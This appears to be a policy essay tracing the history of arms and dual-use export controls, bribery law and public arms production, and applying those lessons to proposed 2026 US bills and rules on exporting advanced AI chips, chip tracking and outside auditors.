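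A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987) that export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985. About $1.4 billion of that was lost sales to the Soviet bloc, and nearly $6 billion was lost sales to other Western countries, whose buyers disliked the delays and the American conditions on resale. Companies' own paperwork cost roughly $500 million. Such estimates depend on guesses about what customers would have bought, but the pattern matches that of the later satellite rules, which also lost American firms more business in friendly countries than in hostile ones.

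CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### The Arms Export Control Act

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 lets American officials refuse a licence on foreign-policy grounds, which they could not do in Cuse's case. They must consider whether a sale would contribute to an arms race or make a conflict more likely. A foreign buyer needs American consent before passing the arms on. Exporters must also report the commissions and political contributions they pay to win sales.

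Such a law gives a supplier less reason to persuade foreign customers and more reason to persuade licensing officials. The supplier also risks losing its licences, but the government may need it too much to take them away. ITT, the main maker of night-vision goggles for the US Army, pleaded guilty in 2007 to sending controlled night-vision technology to China, Singapore and Britain. It paid $100 million, a little over 1 percent of its yearly sales, but the government let it spend half of that on developing better goggles, and it went on supplying the Army.

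Dual-use goods fall under separate rules, but they raise the same question of whether penalties are large enough to deter violations. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed in 2023 to pay BIS $300 million for selling Huawei 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion. Its two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei when the rules changed in 2020, and Seagate took over their share. BIS said the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. A company that cared only about money would still gain from such sales, on average, if it expected to be caught less than about half the time.

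Officials can also check what happens to licensed arms after delivery. Through a programme called Blue Lantern, the State Department inspects a few hundred shipments a year, out of tens of thousands of licences. The 1976 act also requires the government to notify Congress before large sales, which matters more for the chip proposals of 2026. Congress has never blocked a sale by passing a formal resolution against it. It came closest in 1986, when President Reagan vetoed a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. But Reagan had already dropped the Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile, from the package to win votes. The notice requirement has mostly worked this way, by leading presidents to shrink or delay sales before a vote.

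### Bribery, Lockheed and the 1977 act

Licensing did not stop arms makers from bribing foreign officials. The Nye Committee had found that almost every company it investigated had done so at times. The companies called it "doing the needful". A Colt agent described selling arms as a matter of "lies, deceit, hypocrisy, greed, and graft". The committee considered bribery a moral failing and also a danger to peace, because officials who took bribes bought arms their countries did not need.

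Forty years later, bribing a foreign official was still not a crime in the United States. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Frank Church investigated Lockheed, an aircraft maker that Congress had rescued with $250 million in loan guarantees in 1971. Lockheed had paid about $12.6 million to agents and officials in Japan to sell its airliners, and $1.1 million to Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands. It had also paid more than $100 million in commissions to Adnan Khashoggi, its agent in Saudi Arabia. Japanese prosecutors charged a former prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, with taking some of the money paid in Japan, and a court convicted him in 1983. Lockheed's president, Carl Kotchian, said that the payments had broken no American law and that the company would have lost the Japanese order without them.

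More than 400 American companies eventually admitted to questionable payments totalling over $300 million. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win business. It also required listed companies to keep accurate accounts and working internal controls. A listed company that records a bribe as a consulting fee breaks the law even if prosecutors can't prove who received the money. These requirements deal with deliberate ignorance better than American export rules do, since those rules encourage compliance programmes but generally do not require them.

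In the law's first 25 years or so, the government typically brought only a handful of cases a year. Lockheed was caught again in 1995 and paid $24.8 million over a bribe to a member of the Egyptian parliament. Penalties later grew. The British arms maker BAE paid $400 million in 2010 for making false statements to the US government about its anti-bribery programme and its commissions. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay France, Britain and the United States €3.6 billion, and the American charges included failing to report commissions under the arms-export rules. Compliance can also cost more than the penalty, as it did for the retailer Walmart, which spent over $900 million investigating its conduct abroad and rebuilding its controls, and paid $282 million to settle.

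Economists disagree about how much business American companies lost because of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. John Graham found in 1984 that their share of trade with corrupt countries had not fallen. James Hines, in *Forbidden Payment* (1995), found that their investment and aircraft sales there had. Both may be right if the law hurt most in industries like aircraft, where bribes decided large single orders. American companies complained for twenty years that European competitors could still bribe, and sometimes deduct the bribes from their taxes. In 1997 the industrial countries signed a convention against foreign bribery, which put their companies under similar rules, roughly as CoCom had done for machine tool exports.

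A government can still put sales ahead of enforcing bribery law. In 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation of BAE's Saudi contracts after the Saudi government threatened to stop sharing intelligence. In February 2025 President Trump paused new cases under the 1977 Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, arguing that the law put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines.

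### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Arms Trade Treaty

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. Its 42 members, including Russia, agree on control lists and tell one another about certain exports. Members must report some approvals of sales that another member has refused, but no member can veto another's sale. The reporting makes it slightly more embarrassing to undercut an ally but hardly changes what the supplier earns. Members adopt changes to the lists by consensus, so Russia has been able to obstruct controls on the technology it wants.

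China isn't a member. The United States acted alone when it restricted AI chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own controls on the machines in 2023. For about nine months, American makers of the machines faced tighter limits than ASML, the Dutch company that dominates one stage of chipmaking.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, bars governments from licensing arms exports that they know will be used for genocide or attacks on civilians. They must also refuse a licence where the risk of serious violations outweighs the benefits. The treaty covers conventional arms and ammunition, so it does not apply to AI chips. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and in 2019 Trump said he would withdraw the signature. Russia never signed, and China joined in 2020.

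Courts have occasionally given such tests some force. In June 2019 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the British government had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen, because it had not concluded whether earlier Saudi air strikes had broken the laws of war. Britain stopped granting new licences for about a year. Ministers then reviewed the strikes, called the possible violations isolated incidents and resumed licensing. BAE, the main supplier, held valid licences throughout the pause.

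### Machine tools for Iraq

A licence makes a firm follow its government's policy. It does nothing to make the policy wise. The best-documented case is British.

During the war between Iran and Iraq, Britain's guidelines barred new orders for defence equipment that would significantly help either side prolong the fighting. After the ceasefire of August 1988, three junior ministers agreed to interpret the guidelines more loosely. They did not announce the change, and ministers kept telling Parliament that the policy was the same. Matrix Churchill, an Iraqi-owned machine-tool maker in Coventry, got licences to export lathes that Iraqi factories used to make shells. Officials had known from intelligence since late 1987 where such machines were going, and they approved some of the early licences partly to protect the source. Paul Henderson, the company's managing director, was also passing information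 to British intelligence.

Customs officers, who had not been told all of this, prosecuted Henderson and two colleagues for misdescribing the machines as civilian. Alan Clark, the former trade minister, had earlier encouraged manufacturers to stress the peaceful uses. The trial collapsed in November 1992 when he agreed in court that he had been "economical with the actualité" about the machines' likely use, since the executives could hardly have deceived a government that already knew it.

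Sir Richard Scott, the judge the prime minister had asked to investigate, published his report in February 1996. He found that ministers had given Parliament misleading answers, but accepted that the minister chiefly responsible for them had not meant to mislead. The government survived the debate on the report by one vote. Scott also criticised the law, a 1939 emergency power that let ministers control exports with almost no duty to explain their reasons. Parliament replaced it in 2002.

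The US Commerce Department also approved 771 licences for dual-use exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, worth about $1.5 billion. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Britain and the United States were soon at war with a country whose arms industry they had licensed their firms to equip.

A chip exporter in 2026 could be in Matrix Churchill's position, obeying officials who have warnings they haven't shared. *Nvidia Chips to China* (Lee, 2026) gives a timeline of the warnings that reached the Trump administration about Nvidia's chips and of what it did or failed to do. A supplier can fairly defend itself by saying it had a licence, unless it lobbied for the policy under which it got one.

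### Navy yards against private yards

Four of the seven senators on the Senate Munitions Committee (the Nye Committee) concluded that licences and profit limits were not enough, and that the government should make most of its own arms. Their evidence came largely from shipbuilding, where the committee compared vessels the Navy built in its own yards with those it bought.

| Ships | Navy yards compared with private yards |
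| --- | --- |
| Cruisers, 1927 | $2.12 million cheaper |
| Cruisers, 1929 | $1.84 million cheaper |
| Cruisers, 1933 | Lowest estimate $1.12 million under the lowest private fixed-price bid |
| Light destroyers | Average estimate $0.94 million under the lowest private fixed-price bid |

The figures do not prove that the navy yards built ships more efficiently. New York Shipbuilding made a profit of $2.95 million on the *Chester*, a cruiser of the 1927 programme. That was 36.9 percent of the ship's cost, so the company must have spent about $8 million and charged nearly $11 million. If the navy yards saved $2.1 million on a ship at that price, they spent about $8.8 million, roughly a tenth more than the company did. The public paid more because of the company's profit, and perhaps not because of any waste. The later figures are also estimates, which tend to be lower than final bills.

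The senators' case was stronger on regulation. In 1934 Congress limited shipbuilders' profits to 11.1 percent of cost, but the Navy had no staff to examine costs, and the Treasury would check only after a ship was finished, three or four years later. Soon after the law passed, the shipbuilders and their suppliers met to agree on how to calculate overhead. A company could keep more money by assigning more of its general expenses to naval work. Ten percent extra overhead on the two aircraft carriers at Newport News would have brought the company $2 million, more than a 5 percent profit would have. The committee thought auditors could catch this only by examining all of a yard's commercial work as well.

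The Senate Munitions Committee expected regulators to do no better in wartime. In its *Report on War Department Bills S. 1716-S. 1722* (1936), it wrote that the government would have to rely largely on industry for information about costs. It also expected the control agencies to recruit men from industry who would sympathise with industry's arguments.

The other three senators agreed that the industry needed strict control, but thought that control would serve peace, defence and economy better than public ownership in all but a few cases. Britain's royal commission reached a similar view the same year. Public ownership alone would not have ended foreign sales. Norway's state-owned Kongsberg, for example, supplied the computers for Toshiba Machine's illegal exports.

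The United States later tried something close to the majority's plan. In the Second World War the government paid for about two thirds of the new war factories and hired companies to run many of them. Du Pont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for a fee of one dollar, partly because its executives did not want to be called merchants of death again. After 1946 the government owned all American nuclear weapons production, and no company could sell the product to a rival. Public ownership removed the commercial motive but not the rivalry with the Soviet Union, and the American stockpile grew from a handful of bombs to about 31,000 by 1967.

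### The case for public AI

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue for public AI development on grounds close to Nye's. They contend that a government relying on a few large technology firms risks high costs, lock-in and conflicts of interest, and should build its own capacity alongside them. A public laboratory could also serve as a yardstick, as the senators wanted the navy yards to do, because officials would have staff who could test companies' claims about what their models can do.

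A second group wants the US government to run AI development in order to beat China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take over the development of advanced AI, largely to keep its secrets from China. That November a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI. Such a project would deal with the security conflict, since it would sell nothing abroad, but it might make the safety conflict worse, because the people in charge of testing would work for the people trying to beat China.

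Either version would need tens of billions of dollars, and the government would still buy its chips from Nvidia or AMD, as the Energy Department does now.

### Tracking chips after delivery

The US government has so far preferred to add new controls to the licence. In early December 2026, Congress was considering three bills on AI chips, and the government had adopted or proposed several other measures.

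| Control | What it changes for the supplier | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip Security Act | Not knowing where its chips are stops being an excuse | In the planned defence bill, not yet law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | A friendly president can no longer open the market for the best chips alone | In the planned defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Foreign toolmakers lose sales that help Huawei replace American chips | In the planned defence bill, not yet law |
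| Limits on remote access | Renting to large Chinese customers abroad needs a licence | BIS rule in force since 19 November; a statute is pending |
| Duties to know the customer | The supplier, and not the government, must settle doubts about a buyer | In force for chip factories; a cloud version stalled |
| Outside auditors | Somebody outside the company examines its controls | Voluntary, due by 31 December |

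The Chip Security Act would require Commerce to ensure that exported advanced chips carry some means of detecting diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over diverted chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Congressman Bill Huizenga.

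One possible way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but its failure to answer would be a warning. The method works only if the chip holds a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine.

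Such tracking would change a supplier's incentives a good deal. Export liability often depends on what the supplier knew, so a company that can locate its chips can no longer defend itself by saying it didn't know where they were. This may explain a difference between what Nvidia and its trade association have said. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could track its chips. The staff put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word. It is easier to believe now that Nvidia has begun doing something similar. On 30 November, just before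 Huang testified to Congress, the company expanded its export-control programme (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). It will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tracking software.

The bill would let Commerce choose from mechanisms that include audits, inventories and location signals, and would give it a year after the law passed to require one. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described layperson, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections instead of surprise ones, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case support this objection.

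Tracking data-centre chips would probably do nothing about Nvidia's smaller products. In August 2026 Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, in a Russian cruise missile. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Russian drones carrying the same module had chosen their own targets in tests and killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Nvidia said that it did not sell Jetsons in Russia but that resellers offered them.

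### A congressional veto on chip licences

The AI OVERWATCH Act would mainly constrain the president. According to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), the Senate version, which Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced on 30 April, would require the Commerce Department to make certifications and give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing exports of advanced chips to rival countries. It would also ban sales of the most capable chips to those countries and speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies. Faster exports to allies would avoid the mistake of the satellite rules, which treated allied buyers much like Chinese ones.

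The AI OVERWATCH Act has softened since January, when the House committee approved a version that would have cancelled existing licences and refused all new ones until the administration produced a strategy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, from Senator Jim Banks' office, describes the later text as writing Trump's January 2026 chip rule into law. In the form reported on 4 December, the act would ban sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

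The ban would not immediately cost Nvidia anything, because the administration already doesn't allow Blackwell sales to China. Its value is that it would make the policy harder to change. Nvidia got the H200 approved largely by persuading the president and a few officials. Under the act, it would have to persuade Congress to let it sell a better chip while the ban lasted.

The power to block other licences looks weaker. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overrule the executive only by passing a law, which the president can veto. If the final text works like the arms-sales notices, opponents of an H200 licence would need two thirds of both houses to override a veto. Notice to Congress would still give critics a month to ask publicly why a company with Chinese military ties should get the chips, and that might lead officials to quietly refuse the riskiest buyers.

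### Limiting what Huawei can buy

The MATCH Act targets the replacement share. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators weakened the servicing rule, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of having to stop.

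ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so it has far more to lose there than Nvidia, which has told investors to expect none. Under CoCom, the allies decided on export controls together. The MATCH Act would have Washington set the terms and the deadline, which is quicker but gives the Dutch and Japanese governments less reason to enforce the rules vigorously.

### Where the three bills stand

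The Senate Armed Services leaders agreed in July 2026 to include all three bills in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The House passed its own defence bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the bills for the first time, according to Politico's reporting (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. The leaders had not released the final text by 4 December.

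Brendan Steinhauser, whose advocacy group supports chip controls, put the chance of at least a couple of these measures passing at as much as 65 percent. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) also quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Trump would have to sign a defence bill containing them because he wants the military spending. Talking Points Memo reported that a veto-proof majority was possible. But the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers first, also looked promising before Congress dropped it from the final defence bill in December 2025. Steinhauser's estimate accounts for that risk better than the more optimistic reports do.

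### Knowing the customer and limiting remote access

Banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious ones. TD Bank paid about $3 billion in 2024 for failing to do so. AI suppliers have lighter duties. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any that train large models, but it does not seem to have finished the rule.

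In January 2025, after TSMC had made processors that ended up with Huawei, BIS adopted a stricter rule for chip factories. It now presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for it. A manufacturer therefore loses a doubtful sale unless somebody reliable removes the doubt, whereas under the ordinary standard it could make the sale as long as officials could not show that it knew the truth. A similar presumption for data centres in countries with many Chinese tenants would have made Nvidia ask about Megaspeed's customers in 2023, but it would also have slowed thousands of ordinary sales.

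The November 2026 rule on remote access is a partial measure, since it applies only when an exporter knows whom a foreign data centre will serve. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, cited the rule when arguing against further restrictions, telling CNBC that "the remote access has been curtailed". But the next administration could easily drop the rule, as Trump's officials dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule.

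A statute would last longer. According to Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*, Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden tried in 2025 to add the Remote Access Security Act to that year's defence bill. The act would bring remote use of controlled chips under export law. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate did not take it up separately. McCormick's language on remote access is now part of the AI OVERWATCH Act.

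Another proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would set up a scheme at BIS to reward whistleblowers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed it, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*, but it is not one of the three bills in the defence package. An employee of a trading company exposed the Toshiba sale, and staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew that a customer was using a false name. A reward might have brought the Cadence sales to light years earlier. The stock-market regulator's similar scheme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2011, which suggests that money brings people forward.

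### Outside auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

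Of these measures, the accord comes closest to addressing safe AI development. The chip bills govern who may have computing power, but none requires anyone to test a model. An auditor could find, for example, that a company had skipped its own safety checks to release a model sooner, but whether the auditor would report this depends largely on who chooses and pays it.

Factories in Gujarat, in western India, had to hire environmental auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves, and the auditors reported many plants that exceeded the pollution limit as just under it. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit,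 and the plants then cut their pollution.

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Nothing public suggests that the government will assign auditors, pay them or recheck their work, or that a company would face a penalty for a bad report. An auditor that wants its contract renewed will have much the same reason to be tactful as du Pont had with its German partners. The companies also have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so they will probably set the terms of the first contracts themselves.
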